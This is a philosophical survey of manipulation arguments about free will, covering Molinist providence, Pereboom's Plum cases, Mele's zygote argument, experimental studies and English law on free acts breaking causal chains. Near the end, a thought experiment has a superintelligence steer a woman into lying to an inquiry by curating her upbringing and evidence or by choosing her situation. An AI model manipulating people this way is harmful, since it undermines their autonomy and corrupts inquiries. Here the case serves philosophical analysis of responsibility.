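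This would also stop Climenhaga and Rubio's argument, because God's decision and the counterfactuals would no longer guarantee what anyone does. But then there is a world where it is certain that Anna will lie and she tells the truth. If such certainty can turn out to be wrong, it is a poor basis for a plan that cannot fail. It is also hard to say what "she would lie" means if she can be in exactly those circumstances and not lie. In *Reply to My Friendly Critics*, Hasker (2022) views the offer "with bemusement". Koons admits that it leaves room for cases like Zimmerman's, where God could use specks of dust to control people.

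### The consequence argument

Molinists usually want to say that causal determinism would take away the ability to do otherwise. The best-known argument for this is Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument. Let N*p* mean that *p* is true and that no human being has, or ever had, a choice about it. Let H be the complete state of the world at some time in the distant past, L the laws of nature, and P any truth about what someone does. If determinism is true, H and L together guarantee P, so:

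- N((H & L) → P)
- N(H & L)
- Therefore, N(P)

In words, nobody has a choice about the past and the laws, or about what follows from them, so nobody has a choice about what they do. Perszyk noticed that the same reasoning works against Molinism. Let *a* be a full description of Anna's circumstances, which we may suppose no human being chose, and let *b* be her lying:

- N(((*a* > *b*) & *a*) → *b*)
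- N((*a* > *b*) & *a*)
- Therefore, N(*b*)

A Molinist has to reject the second line, using Flint's reply. Anna could have told the truth, and if she had, *a* > *b* would have been false, so in this weak sense she has a choice about it. But David Lewis defended compatibilism in the same way. He said a person in a deterministic world could have raised her hand, and if she had, the laws would have been slightly different, though she would not have broken any law. If such a weak power is enough to give Anna a choice, it is hard to see why it is not enough for the person in Lewis's example.

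Edward Wierenga tried to separate the two cases by arguing that the history of the world up to the moment of choice includes the laws but not the counterfactuals, so only the laws are fixed. Cohen answers that Lewis can leave the laws out of that history for the same reason Wierenga leaves out the counterfactuals, which is that including them would rule out the ability each wants to protect.

Cohen then compares the laws and the counterfactuals with a truth about the past that doesn't threaten anyone's freedom. If Jones sits down in five minutes, it was already true 250 million years ago that the supercontinent Pangaea existed 250 million years before he would sit down. Jones is still free, because this is true partly because he sits down. Unless laws are mere summaries of what happens, they don't depend in this way on what people do, and neither do the counterfactuals that God plans with.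 By this test, Anna has no more choice about the counterfactuals than about the laws.

Until someone finds a relevant difference, a Molinist cannot use the consequence argument against determinism. A Molinist who answers Climenhaga and Rubio by denying that free agents must be the ultimate source of their acts also cannot use that requirement to argue against determinism. Causes might still take away freedom even though counterfactuals do not, but that claim would need its own defence. Without one, a Molinist has little reason to reject the compatibilist view that God can determine what people freely do.

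## The charge that God manipulates people through circumstances

Hasker, Adams, and Climenhaga and Rubio argue that the truths God uses to plan would leave people unfree. Other critics object to the planning itself, arguing that God would manipulate people by creating them and choosing their surroundings because of what they will then do.

Anderson's thesis *On Molinism and Manipulation* distinguishes three senses of "manipulation." The first is morally neutral handling, as when a physician manipulates a limb or an accountant manipulates figures. Any God who plans events without risk manipulates in this sense. The second is improper control of people that undermines their capacities as responsible agents. The third concerns the amount of control, and the complaint is that God settles every detail. Anderson allows that a person manipulated in the second sense might be exploited and yet free.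 The thesis concludes that Molinist providence is objectionable manipulation and that it leaves people with only a compatibilist kind of freedom. These conclusions are separate, but many critics move quickly from the first to the second.

### A prison with unlocked doors

Langtry (1996), in *God and the Best*, imagines a prison governor who can predict, five minutes ahead, when a prisoner will form the intention to leave. She normally keeps the doors unlocked. When she foresees an attempt, she starts a process that locks them four minutes later, a minute before the prisoner makes up his mind. While the doors are unlocked, a prisoner can in a sense leave, since the governor could not stop him if he tried. But the prisoners have wanted to leave for years, and the governor holds them as securely as if she had chained them to the walls.

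Langtry uses the case in an argument about whether God could create a best possible world. He assumes that such a world would contain many free right choices and no wrong ones. Suppose such a world is feasible and God's goodness guarantees that God will create one. Then God arranges everything with the overriding aim that nobody ever does wrong. The absence of wrongdoing is "built in to the structure of the creation", as firmly as a law of nature, so nobody is free to do wrong. But a best world was supposed to contain people who are free to do wrong and choose not to. Langtry concludes that God cannot create a best world if God's goodness would require God to create one.

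A Molinist might answer that people in that world could still do wrong, and that if they had, different counterfactuals would have been true and God might have had no best world to create. Langtry replies that although it may be up to him whether he now recites the second thousand digits of pi, it is surely not up to him whether there are any circumstances God could produce in which he would recite them. Likewise, he argues, it is not up to people whether God has a world without wrongdoing to choose from. He admits that he has no decisive proof of this.

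Unlike Molina's God, the governor gets her result by locking doors, so her prisoners try to leave and fail. If God has Anna answer in private because she would tell the truth there, she does not try to lie and find that she can't. In both cases, though, the opportunity depends on the prediction. A prisoner has an open door only because he is not about to use it, much as Law's Adam is in the garden only because he would eat the fruit. Langtry's conclusion also concerns a world that God arranges to exclude all wrongdoing. People do wrong in the actual world, so his argument does not show that they are unfree.

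Following Langtry, Nick Trakakis made the charge general in 2006. He argued that choosing a world on the basis of counterfactuals of freedom makes God a manipulator, and so removes or at least diminishes people's free will. Hasker had already said something similar. When Flint joked that the God of open theism was the greatest conceivable bookie, Hasker replied that a God who takes no risks is the greatest conceivable manipulator. Bergmann points out that only the last step of the general objection, the claim about freedom, is new to Molinists, who already say that God brings about what people do by choosing their circumstances. One can call this manipulation, but the critic still has to show that it takes away freedom.

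### Gale's puppeteer

In *Freedom and the Free Will Defense*, Gale (1990) tries to show that God manipulates people through circumstances. He first argues that the Molinist God *causes* what people do. He imagines a machine with a button that starts a random process, which may or may not release poison gas into a stadium holding 50,000 people. Somebody who presses the button by accident, without knowing what will follow, does not cause the deaths in the sense that matters to morality and law. Somebody who knows by extrasensory perception that the gas would be released, and presses the button for that reason, does cause them, even though the process is still random. Gale argues that God is in a position like the second person's.

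Gale does not think that causing someone to act always takes away their freedom. If he tells an amorous man that Alice would like to go out with him, and the man telephones her, Gale has caused the call, but the man made it freely and from his own character. Gale proposes two principles for identifying cases where freedom is lost. The first is that a person is not free if her actions result from a psychology that someone else has intentionally determined. His example is a husband, an expert in cybernetics, who rewires his wife's brain so that she always wants to cook and clean. She does what she wants, but her husband has given her those wants. The second principle is that one person has "freedom-canceling control" over another if he causes most of what the other does, as the puppeteer Stromboli does when he moves Pinocchio by wires. Gale thinks God's relation to people satisfies both principles,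 because God gives them their psychological make-up and knowingly brings about everything they do.

David Blumenthal put a difficult case to Gale, in which a woman is so ignorant that, before every act, there is some fact that would change her mind if she knew it. A friend knows all these facts and tells her the relevant one each time, and so causes everything she does. If one timely piece of information leaves the man who telephones Alice free, it is not obvious why a lifetime of such information would make this woman unfree. Gale calls it suspect to infer that all of a person's acts could be free when caused this way because some could be. He reports Michael Slote's view that she would feel too dependent on the friend to have the independence that freedom needs. But her feelings could not settle the question for Molinism, since people do not usually notice God arranging their circumstances.

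Gale also considers the difference that Stromboli, the puppeteer, could have made Pinocchio do the opposite, whereas God cannot get Anna to tell the truth in a situation where she would lie. Gale replies that this power would make the control stronger, but that control can take away freedom without it. He adds that God makes up for lacking it by creating the whole person, which Stromboli did not do.

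Morriston (2003), in *Does Plantinga's God Have Freedom-Canceling Control Over His Creatures?*, rejects both principles, although he does not believe in middle knowledge himself. Suppose the husband's rewiring only makes it *likely* that his wife will cook. She may still refuse, and nobody would then say that the refusal was his doing. So if she cooks, it does not follow that she was unable to do otherwise or bears no responsibility. Libertarians think character always inclines people in this way without determining what they do. Unlike the rewired wife, people also form much of their adult character through earlier choices.

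On the second principle, Morriston says Gale has changed the meaning of "cause". In the gas case, causing the deaths means being accountable for them. God may be accountable for what Anna does, but two people can be accountable for the same act. Stromboli takes away Pinocchio's freedom because he pulls the wires and the laws of nature do the rest. Anna's act, by contrast, depends on both God's choice of her situation and Anna herself.

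Morriston then poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that Anna is unfree because God arranged her circumstances. If what she would do is outside her control, she is unfree whether or not anybody knows about it or acts on it, just as libertarians think that determinism threatens freedom whether or not somebody set up the causes. If it is within her control, a libertarian has no reason to object to God taking it into account.

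The first half of the dilemma seems right, but the second overlooks that the way an arranger uses a prediction can affect what a person is able to do. The governor's predictions would confine nobody if she never locked a door, and Law's Adam could easily refrain from the fruit if his existence did not depend on his eating it. This supports Gale only where the arranger's plan removes an option or makes a person's presence depend on how they will choose, so it does not show that control through circumstances always takes away freedom.

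### Voodoo worlds

Dean Zimmerman's *Yet Another Anti-Molinist Argument* (2009) describes an extreme case of such control. He thinks Molinists must allow that almost any combination of counterfactuals could have been true, including one in which Eve's response to temptation depends on the pattern of the dust before the Big Bang. God could then settle what she does by arranging the dust billions of years before she exists, without intervening in her life.

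Zimmerman extends this to every act open to every possible creature, and calls the condition transworld manipulability. In the model with Anna and Ben, on the first list of what they would do, God could get a lie or the truth from either of them, but only by choosing between a private and a public setting. God could not get Anna to tell the truth in public. In a world where everyone is transworldly manipulable, God could do so by changing some further detail. People would then place no limit on God's plans, whereas in Rubio's case the list leaves God hardly anything to decide. Zimmerman calls these "voodoo worlds", and says that in them we would be "too easy to control to be free".

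A Molinist might agree that nobody would be free in such a world and conclude that God could not have created free creatures if he had faced such a list. Zimmerman at first thought Molinists would find this hard to accept, but he withdrew the point in 2011 because they already believe that an unlucky list can limit what God is able to create. He still insisted that Molinists who give this reply are inconsistent, because they think people in our world are free under the same kind of control.

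Bergmann answers that the objection combines two complaints: that the dust is irrelevant to anything Eve might choose, and that God's control is complete. The second complaint would be just as strong if God controlled everyone through things that plainly do matter to them.

Bergmann's principle that only Eve's mental states and things that affect them are relevant to her free acts excludes the dust. But it doesn't exclude a tune from the next room or a slight headache, because a circumstance only has to have some effect on her mind. God could still control people through trifles that give them no reason to act as they do, as long as they noticed the trifle or it affected them unconsciously.

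### Whether complete control is worse than ordinary control

The complaint about completeness depends on a claim about what freedom is. Zimmerman reports that Molinists usually insist that he could be under another person's complete control, placing no limits on what that person may decide he will do, and still be perfectly free. He is tempted to reply that being free *means*, in part, not being under another's complete control, but he admits, "I do not see how to prove this." He offers stories instead, hoping that readers will share his judgement. Flint says that the stories should not move a Molinist, or even a well-informed person who is undecided, and Bergmann agrees. Both add that Eve keeps the counterfactual power that Flint claimed for Elizabeth, though that power is no less disputed here.

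Bergmann makes four further points. The first, drawn from his modest version of Molinism, is that we do not know that everyone could have been transworldly manipulable, because we do not know which lists are possible. He admits that this achieves little, because Zimmerman can ask what would follow if a list on which everyone is transworldly manipulable *were* possible.

His second point is that the extreme case is no worse for freedom than the ordinary one. In Luke 19, Jesus sends two disciples to fetch a donkey and tells them what to say if anyone objects: "The Lord has need of it." Jesus seems to know that these words will get the owner to give it up freely. Zimmerman himself says that if the owner is free, so is the transworldly manipulable person. He concludes that neither is free on the Molinist's account, while Bergmann concludes that both are.

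The comparison shows that the voodoo worlds add little to the older objection, though they may make it more vivid. It does not show which of the two philosophers is right. Many people would say that the owner is free, but they may be picturing someone who hears a reason and agrees, but might have refused. The Molinist has to add that the owner would certainly agree and that Jesus chose the words because of this. The dispute is over whether he would still be free.

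Bergmann's third point is that the word "manipulation" suggests bad motives, harm and lack of respect. If a critic uses it to mean only that God uses middle knowledge to control what people do, it should not carry those suggestions. Terrance Tiessen, a theologian, likewise distinguishes manipulators, who misuse their influence for their own ends, from loving parents, who lead children to what is good for them. Bergmann grants that well-meaning parents can go too far, but he thinks that a creator may properly control creatures in ways that a parent may not control a child, and that a perfect being would never go beyond what respect allows.

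Bergmann's last point is addressed to open theists such as Zimmerman. Their God does not know for certain what Eve will do, but knows human nature, her history and her weaknesses better than anyone, and can change her surroundings at will. Bergmann thinks a loving God would use this knowledge and power for her good. If so, open theists should accept that God steers people as much as God can, and they disagree with Molinists only about how much God can steer them.

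An open theist could deny that love requires God to steer people as much as possible, since a God who values their independence might hold back. Even an open theist who agrees that love requires this can reply that, however skilfully their God steers Eve, she may still do something else, as the rewired wife may refuse to cook. The Molinist God's plan allows for no such surprise, and that difference matters to libertarians. Bergmann's comparison therefore shows that open theists should not object to steering as such, but they can still object to steering that cannot fail.

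### Which replies need a perfect creator

Neither side has proved its claim about freedom. Zimmerman has no argument that complete control rules it out, and Bergmann says only that he is inclined to think the donkey's owner is free. On the narrower question of whether the arranging itself takes away freedom, Morriston's dilemma favors the Molinists. Suppose the dust had fallen into its pattern by chance, and Eve gave in just as she would have if God had arranged it. It is hard to see how she could be free in that case but unfree if God arranged the dust, when the only difference is what somebody intended before the Big Bang. Philosophers dispute a similar point about agents whose choices are causally determined. But Morriston's dilemma doesn't help Molinists if the truths about what Eve would do already make her unfree, as Climenhaga and Rubio argue.

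The replies about freedom do not depend on who arranges the circumstances. Bergmann's principle about mental states, his comparison with the donkey's owner, Flint's demand for an argument and Morriston's dilemma would apply equally to a malicious arranger with middle knowledge. Gale, arguing the other side, likewise says that a controller's good intentions do not make the people controlled any freer.

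Bergmann's points about motives and loving control answer a different charge, that God wrongs people. They do depend on the arranger being God, since they assume someone who made the people concerned, wants only their good and never misjudges what respect requires. Gale argues that Plantinga cannot appeal to God's special status when *freedom* is at stake. If the rules that hold between human beings do not apply to God, Plantinga loses his reason for saying that God could not simply determine what people freely do. That argument does not stop Bergmann from appealing to God's status on the question of what God may rightly do to people.

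No one else who arranges people's circumstances can make the same appeal. Bergmann himself compares the control that the God of open theism has over people to a con artist's control over his marks. Both know how people generally behave, learn a particular person's motives and weak points, and manage that person's surroundings. A con artist's victim may hand over her savings as freely as the owner handed over his donkey, but the con artist has still wronged her.

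## Manipulation arguments against compatibilism, and a machine that arranges situations

Gale and Zimmerman used their stories of puppeteers and dust against Molinism, which assumes libertarian freedom. Opponents of compatibilism tell similar stories, in which someone gets a person to make a particular choice by picking the causes that determine it.

De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give the common form of the argument:

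1. A manipulated agent who meets the compatibilist's conditions for freedom is still not free or responsible.
2. Nothing relevant to freedom or responsibility separates this agent from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are not free or responsible.

The first step depends on a judgement about a particular story, and philosophers have put much of their effort into getting the story right.

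### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom's version has four cases. In each of them Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons, and earlier causes determine that he will. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, summarises them roughly as follows:

1. Just before Plum starts to deliberate, neuroscientists alter his brain so that he reasons more selfishly than he otherwise would.
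2. Neuroscientists program Plum at birth to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. Plum grows up in a community that encourages selfish reasoning.
4. Plum has an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world.

Pereboom judges that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists alter his brain. He finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, and concludes that Plum is not responsible in the ordinary case either. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases.

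The case of direct interference has to be built carefully, because compatibilists already agree that a man acting on an irresistible urge is not free. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom therefore specifies that Plum wants to have the desire he acts on, that he is often selfish anyway, and that he would have held back if his reasons had been different in certain ways. The neuroscientists calculate that 15 units of added egoism are just enough to make Plum kill White, and they add exactly that amount. If Plum had just heard that he was getting a large pay rise, it would have taken 16 units, so 15 would not have been enough and he would have let White live.

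Eddy Nahmias objected that readers will assume the neuroscientists would then have added another unit. Pereboom replied by stipulating that their equipment cannot produce more than 15 units. The stipulation removes a distraction from the argument about determinism, but it makes the neuroscientists unlike most real manipulators, who adjust when something goes wrong.

### A zygote made to order

Alfred Mele's story does without any interference in an adult's brain. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, quotes it in full. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic world, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. From the state of the universe and the laws of nature she works out which zygote, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into someone who brings the event about. She makes that zygote. It becomes Ernie, a healthy and self-controlled man who, thirty years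 later, thinks the matter over, judges that the act is best and does it. Mele's argument then runs:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free or responsible for anything.
2. As regards freedom and responsibility, there is no significant difference between the way his zygote came to exist and the way any other does in a deterministic world.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

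In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, an ordinary couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie in the usual way, intending that he will one day perform the act. Their intention seems irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible for it. Unlike them, Diana knows that her plan will work, but her knowledge adds nothing to the causes that act on Ernie. Morriston's dilemma supports a similar conclusion about Zimmerman's dust.

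An incompatibilist can accept this and say that determinism, not Diana, makes Ernie unfree, and that Diana only helps us notice. Stephen Kearns turned that reply into a dilemma, which De Marco and Cyr report. If the manipulation removes responsibility, ordinary people differ from the manipulated agent and the second step fails. If it does not, we should be able to leave out the manipulator and still describe a determined agent who seems not to be responsible, but the determined agents in Kearns's examples do seem responsible.

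Mickelson suggests that Ernie may instead be unfree because he played no part in making himself the person he is. That would be bad luck and would not depend on deterministic laws. Nobody else made themselves from nothing either, so if this explanation is right, nobody is free, whether or not determinism is true, and Diana is as irrelevant to Ernie's lack of freedom as John and Mary are.

### Saying that Plum is responsible

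A "hard-line" reply accepts that the manipulated agent is responsible. Michael McKenna defends one in *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008) by taking the four cases in reverse order. He argues that an open-minded person who hears about Plum's ordinary upbringing has no decisive reason to deny that he is responsible, and should suspend judgement. If there is no relevant difference between neighbouring cases, that person should also suspend judgement when the neuroscientists interfere. McKenna adds that the closest real-life parallels to what happens to Plum are the radical changes that some new parents and religious converts undergo without foreseeing or controlling them.

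McKenna's reversal produces a stalemate between compatibilists and their opponents. If no relevant difference separates the cases in a chain, one can start with a verdict about the case at either end and apply it to the rest. Pereboom thinks it is wrong to give special weight to judgements about ordinary cases, but he concedes that a compatibilist who does not share his judgement about Plum is not being irrational.

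Patrick Todd argued in 2011 that Pereboom had tried to prove more than he needed to. Suppose you would rate Plum's blame at seven out of ten, but lower it to four when you hear about the neuroscientists. You still blame him, but less. If there is no relevant difference between Plum and someone whose actions are causally determined in the ordinary way, you must also think that determinism reduces everyone's blame. Todd doubts that a compatibilist can explain how determinism could reduce blame without removing it.

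According to De Marco and Cyr, Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney both reply that compatibilists can accept some reduction in blame. Montminy and Tinney propose a better answer. They argue that the neuroscientists make it harder for Plum to do the right thing than it is for most people. That is a familiar reason to blame someone less, and it does not apply to everybody in a deterministic world. Their answer does not help with Ernie, though, because Diana may have made him someone for whom doing right is no harder than usual. To resist Todd's argument in Ernie's case, a compatibilist has to say either that learning about Diana should not change our view of Ernie at all or that her plan makes a difference.

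### Looking for a difference

"Soft-line" replies accept that the manipulated agent is not responsible and look for a difference between this agent and the rest of us, often in the agent's past. Mele describes Chuck, who enjoys killing because he deliberately hardened himself when he was young. Psychologists implant Chuck's values overnight in Sally, a gentle woman, and each then kills someone. They have the same values at the time, but Sally seems not to be responsible, and a natural explanation is that the psychologists bypassed her ability to examine her values and accept or reject them. Harry Frankfurt would disagree, since he holds that responsibility depends only on what is in people's minds when they act, however it got there.

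Ernie is a problem for this explanation, because Diana finished her work before he had any abilities to bypass. Some philosophers therefore hold that the act's connection with another agent's plan, rather than bypassing, undermines responsibility. But suppose an electromagnetic storm had changed Sally's values in the same way. If she would still not be responsible, it doesn't take anyone's plan to undermine responsibility. De Marco argues that such cases give someone who appeals to bypassing no reason to appeal to the manipulator instead.

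Turyn's own reply is that people's ability to decide for good reasons can be "masked", partly or completely. A fragile glass in bubble wrap is still fragile, but the wrapping masks its fragility by keeping it from breaking when dropped. We blame someone less for a rude remark made under great stress, and Turyn thinks this is because the stress interfered with an ability the person still had. The neuroscientists interfere with Plum's reasoning in the same way, whereas determinism as such doesn't interfere with anything. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, goes further, denying that Plum's decision is an exercise of his intentional agency at all.

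These replies explain what is wrong with pressing the button, but not what would be wrong with programming Plum at birth. John Martin Fischer holds that Plum is responsible if the manipulation happens only at the start of his life. This seems the most defensible position for a compatibilist, but it means that Diana can determine, before Ernie is born, everything he will ever do, and that he will be fully responsible for all of it.

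### The intervener who does nothing

In the usual version of a story Frankfurt told in 1969, a manipulator named Black wants Jones to do something and will make him do it if he shows any sign of deciding otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never acts. Jones could not have avoided doing it, yet he seems responsible, and many philosophers conclude that responsibility does not require alternatives. Cuthbert, who bought his iguana without any help from God's mechanism, is another such case.

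Turyn says that a mask excuses people only if it helps cause what they do and they are not to blame for its being there. This distinguishes Black, who plays no part in Jones's decision, from the neuroscientists, whose button affects Plum's decision. Someone who governs by arranging circumstances falls between the two, because the arrangements help cause what people do but need not interfere with how they decide.

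### What people say about such cases

Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, gave 240 people a story about Bill, who thinks carefully, decides to kill Mrs White, and afterwards fully endorses the killing. Half read that a Dr Z had taken Bill from an orphanage and scripted his whole childhood to produce this result. The others read that Dr Z had planned to do this, but another family adopted Bill, and he came to hate Mrs White by chance. When Bill had not been manipulated, 91% of readers agreed that he killed her of his own free will, compared with 36% when he had.

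Sripada also asked whether Bill had acted on false information and whether the killing reflected who he was "deep down inside". Answers to such questions accounted for 82% of the effect of the manipulation. In a follow-up, 120 people read the manipulation story with an added paragraph explaining that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and acted on his own core values. This time 66% said he acted of his own free will. Sripada concludes that people call manipulated agents unfree because they imagine damage to the agents' minds, not because the agents lack ultimate control. Compatibilists can accept such damage as a reason to call an agent unfree.

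The follow-up is the stronger evidence because Sripada changed what people were told. The 82% comes from comparing the same people's answers to different questions, and someone who had already decided that Bill was unfree might for that reason say that the killing did not reflect the real Bill. Björnsson notes in *Outsourcing the Deep Self* that other researchers have criticised Sripada's use of this kind of statistical model. The fuller description also did not remove the effect, since 66% is still well below 91%.

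Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, investigated which feature of manipulation matters. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 people, using six stories. In one story, a tourist on a Manhattan skyscraper wants a man called Cedric dead. In one version, he drops a nut into a businessman's coffee, knowing that the businessman will kill Cedric rather than be scalded. In another, he drops in a drug that makes the businessman want to kill. In both versions, the businessman kills Cedric intentionally.

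People rated how responsible characters like the businessman were on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 when the manipulator only changed the characters' surroundings and 3.63 when he bypassed their reasoning. For free will alone, the averages were 5.23 and 2.78. Since 4 is the midpoint, people on the whole held characters responsible when someone else had arranged their surroundings, but not when someone else had altered their minds.

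Another experiment compared manipulators who intended the death with manipulators who merely foresaw it. The averages were 4.87 and 5.44, which suggests that a manipulator's purpose lowers the other person's responsibility a little. But the stories that averaged 4.87 here averaged 5.42 with a different group in the later experiment, so this effect is hardly bigger than the difference between two groups of readers. The effect of bypassing is much larger. Murray and Lombrozo point out that this is a problem for the manipulation argument, because people deny responsibility only where the manipulator bypasses someone's reasoning, and determinism as such does not do that.

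### Whether libertarians have the same problem

Manipulation cases also raise a problem for libertarians, even though their free agents are not determined. De Marco and Cyr show this with a story adapted from one of Mele's. Psychologists give a woman called Paru a killer's values, as they did with Sally. She dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker, and until the moment of choice it is open whether she will decide to kill Peter, decide to kill Pecker or faint. She kills Peter. Nothing determined that she would, but she seems no more responsible than Sally.

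Paru's case is an awkward test because she cannot decide to kill nobody. A libertarian can reasonably ask that she have a better alternative than fainting. Suppose the psychologists leave her a real chance of deciding to spare them both. She would then have some freedom, like the rewired wife who might refuse to cook, but many people would still blame her less than Chuck. If so, chance does not cancel the effect of manipulation, and libertarians, like compatibilists, need to explain what is wrong with implanting values.

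An undetermined version of Ernie is harder to construct. De Marco and Cyr know of only one such case in the literature, and say it is difficult to describe an agent who is free by libertarian standards but seems not to be responsible. Molina's God is an arranger of roughly this kind, but Bergmann and Zimmerman disagree about whether people would be free under such a God, so the example cannot settle the matter.

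Todd's argument in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise* puts Molinists in an odd position. He asks why Diana is not nervous. If she had really given Ernie the freedom to do otherwise, she ought to worry that he would use it in a way she did not want. Todd is arguing against compatibilists who say that Ernie could have done otherwise, but Molina's God is not nervous either. A Molinist can answer that being certain what people will do does not take away their power to do something else, but a compatibilist can give the same answer for Diana. Open theists can agree with Todd, because their God is not certain what free people will do and so has reason to be nervous.

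### Three machines

Philosophers who connect these arguments with AI have mostly asked whether a machine could be responsible for what it does, given that somebody designed it. In the three cases below, the machine takes the designer's role, and the question is whether a human is responsible. The verdicts on these cases are this report's own application of the arguments, not findings from that literature. In each case, a superintelligence, a machine far better than any human at almost every intellectual task, has the goal of getting Anna to lie to an inquiry. She thinks about it, lies, and does not regret it.

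In the first case, the machine has chosen her teachers, books and companions since childhood so that she would grow up to value loyalty above truth. In the second, it has not influenced her values, but it predicts with certainty that she would be honest if questioned in private and lie if questioned in public, so it arranges for the inquiry to question her in public. The third is like the second, except that the machine's predictions are right only 90% of the time.

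| What freedom requires | Machine shapes her values | Machine picks the situation, with certainty | Machine picks the situation, 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right state of mind when acting (Frankfurt) | Free | Free | Free |
| Values that did not bypass her judgement | Depends on the upbringing | Free | Free |
| That nobody else planned the act | Unfree, or less responsible | Unfree, or less responsible | Probably less responsible |
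| An undetermined choice (libertarians) | Free only if the upbringing did not determine the lie | Unfree, unless the certainty comes from something like middle knowledge | Free only if the other 10% is a real chance that she will choose honesty |
| Having made herself | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |

The machine that shapes Anna's values is a more capable Dr Z, and Sripada's results suggest that people would disagree about her too, depending on how the story describes her education. Her case is also hard for philosophers who appeal to bypassing. The machine could let Anna hear every objection to putting loyalty first, but always from people she finds unconvincing and at moments when she is likely to reject it. She would use her own judgement throughout, but on material the machine had selected to lead her to a particular conclusion. If she is unfree, bypassing does not explain why, so the theory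 needs a further condition about who controls the evidence.

When the machine only picks the situation, most compatibilists should say that Anna is free, and Murray and Lombrozo's results suggest that most people would hold her responsible. But their stories describe a single intervention by one person, and people might judge a machine that intervened every day more harshly. For Turyn, a lot would depend on why Anna lies in public. Wanting to protect a colleague from disgrace wouldn't mask her abilities, but being so frightened of the crowd that she could hardly think would, even if the inquiry had chosen the room by chance.

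Nahmias's worry about Pereboom's neuroscientists also applies here, because a superintelligence would not be limited to 15 units. If Anna had been braver in front of crowds, the machine would have found another setting in which she would lie. She is responsive to reasons in the setting she is in, but no likely change in her would have spoiled the plan. The settings the machine held in reserve are like Black, since they had no effect on what she did. Anyone who accepts Frankfurt's judgement about Jones should therefore say that these settings make her less able to escape the plan but no less responsible.

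On a libertarian view, if the machine can predict with certainty what Anna will do from facts about her brain and the room, those facts settle her choice, and she is unfree with or without the machine. If nothing settles her choice beforehand, the machine could predict it with certainty only by using middle knowledge, which it cannot get by studying her.

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) treats the prediction itself as a threat to freedom. It accepts that people can be free in a universe governed by impersonal mathematical laws, but not if a machine could predict all of someone's choices and the person could check the predictions afterwards. On this view, a machine that predicted with certainty everything Anna would ever do would show that she is not free, even if it arranged nothing. Predicting one lie with certainty would not show this, nor would predicting her choices with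 90% accuracy.

A libertarian cannot tell from the 90% figure whether Anna is free. The machine may be wrong about one person in ten because it lacks information about people whose choices are all determined. Or each person may have a real 10% chance of choosing honesty. Both possibilities would produce the same record of correct and incorrect predictions, however long the record.

If the chances are real, Anna is as free as libertarians could wish, and the machine can't predict with certainty whether she will lie. Its plans as a whole can still be reliable. If it places a thousand people in situations where each independently has a 90% chance of lying, at least 850 of them will almost certainly lie. The machine can also try again with Anna if she tells the truth. If it can put her in up to three such situations, again independent of one another, the chance that she will be honest in all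 three is one in a thousand, although she is free to be honest each time.

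## Who is to blame when someone sets up another's wrongdoing

Suppose Anna freely lies to an inquiry, and an arranger had the inquiry question her in public because it knew she would lie there. Anna is to blame for the lie. The arranger may be to blame as well, since two people can be responsible for the same act. Its blame depends on whether it caused the lie, whether it intended it, and whether it had a good enough reason. Whether the arrangement reduces Anna's blame is a separate question. An arranger could intend a lie that it did not legally cause, and Anna could deserve as much blame as if nobody had planned anything.

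### Whether a free act breaks the chain

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that when one person creates a situation and a second person exploits it by a "free, deliberate, and informed" act, the first is normally not criminally responsible for the result, unless the two were acting together. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams argued that urging someone to do something may make them much more likely to do it, but doesn't cause them to do it as a stove causes a kettle to boil, because their choice starts a new chain of causes. On this principle, if Anna lied freely and knew what she was doing, the arranger did not cause her lie, however predictable it was.

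The leading English case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*. Simon Kennedy supplied a syringe of heroin to Bosque, who injected himself and died. The Court of Appeal upheld Kennedy's manslaughter conviction, but the House of Lords overturned it in 2007. The Lords held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes the drug himself. They recognised exceptions for people who are young or vulnerable, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake.

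The Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) tested whether a hidden purpose matters, which Kennedy's case had not done because nobody suggested that Kennedy wanted Bosque to die. Peter Farquhar died in 2015, probably from whisky combined with a sedative. Benjamin Field had pretended to love him and persuaded him to change his will. Field admitted fraud but denied murder. The prosecution alleged that he had given Farquhar whisky or the sedative, or smothered him, intending to kill him. The trial judge told the jury that giving the whisky could be a cause of death even if Farquhar agreed to drink it, unless Farquhar knew that Field meant it to kill him.

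An earlier panel of the Court of Appeal had approved this direction, comparing Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him. The 2026 panel disagreed because Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and there was no evidence that he was relying on Field to help him if he got into difficulty. In its view, Field's secret wish that Farquhar should die did not make Farquhar's decision any less free or informed. The prosecution lost its appeal to the Supreme Court in December 2026, as Rhodes (2026) reported in *Benjamin Field*, and Field faces a retrial.

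The Court of Appeal added that the case would be different if someone had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, because he would not have known how dangerous the whisky was. A choice can therefore be uninformed because someone concealed a fact about the act, but not merely because someone concealed a plan. By the same reasoning, Anna's lie is an informed act even if she knows nothing of the arranger. But if the arranger hid from her that the lie would send an innocent colleague to prison, she did not make an informed choice to send the colleague there.

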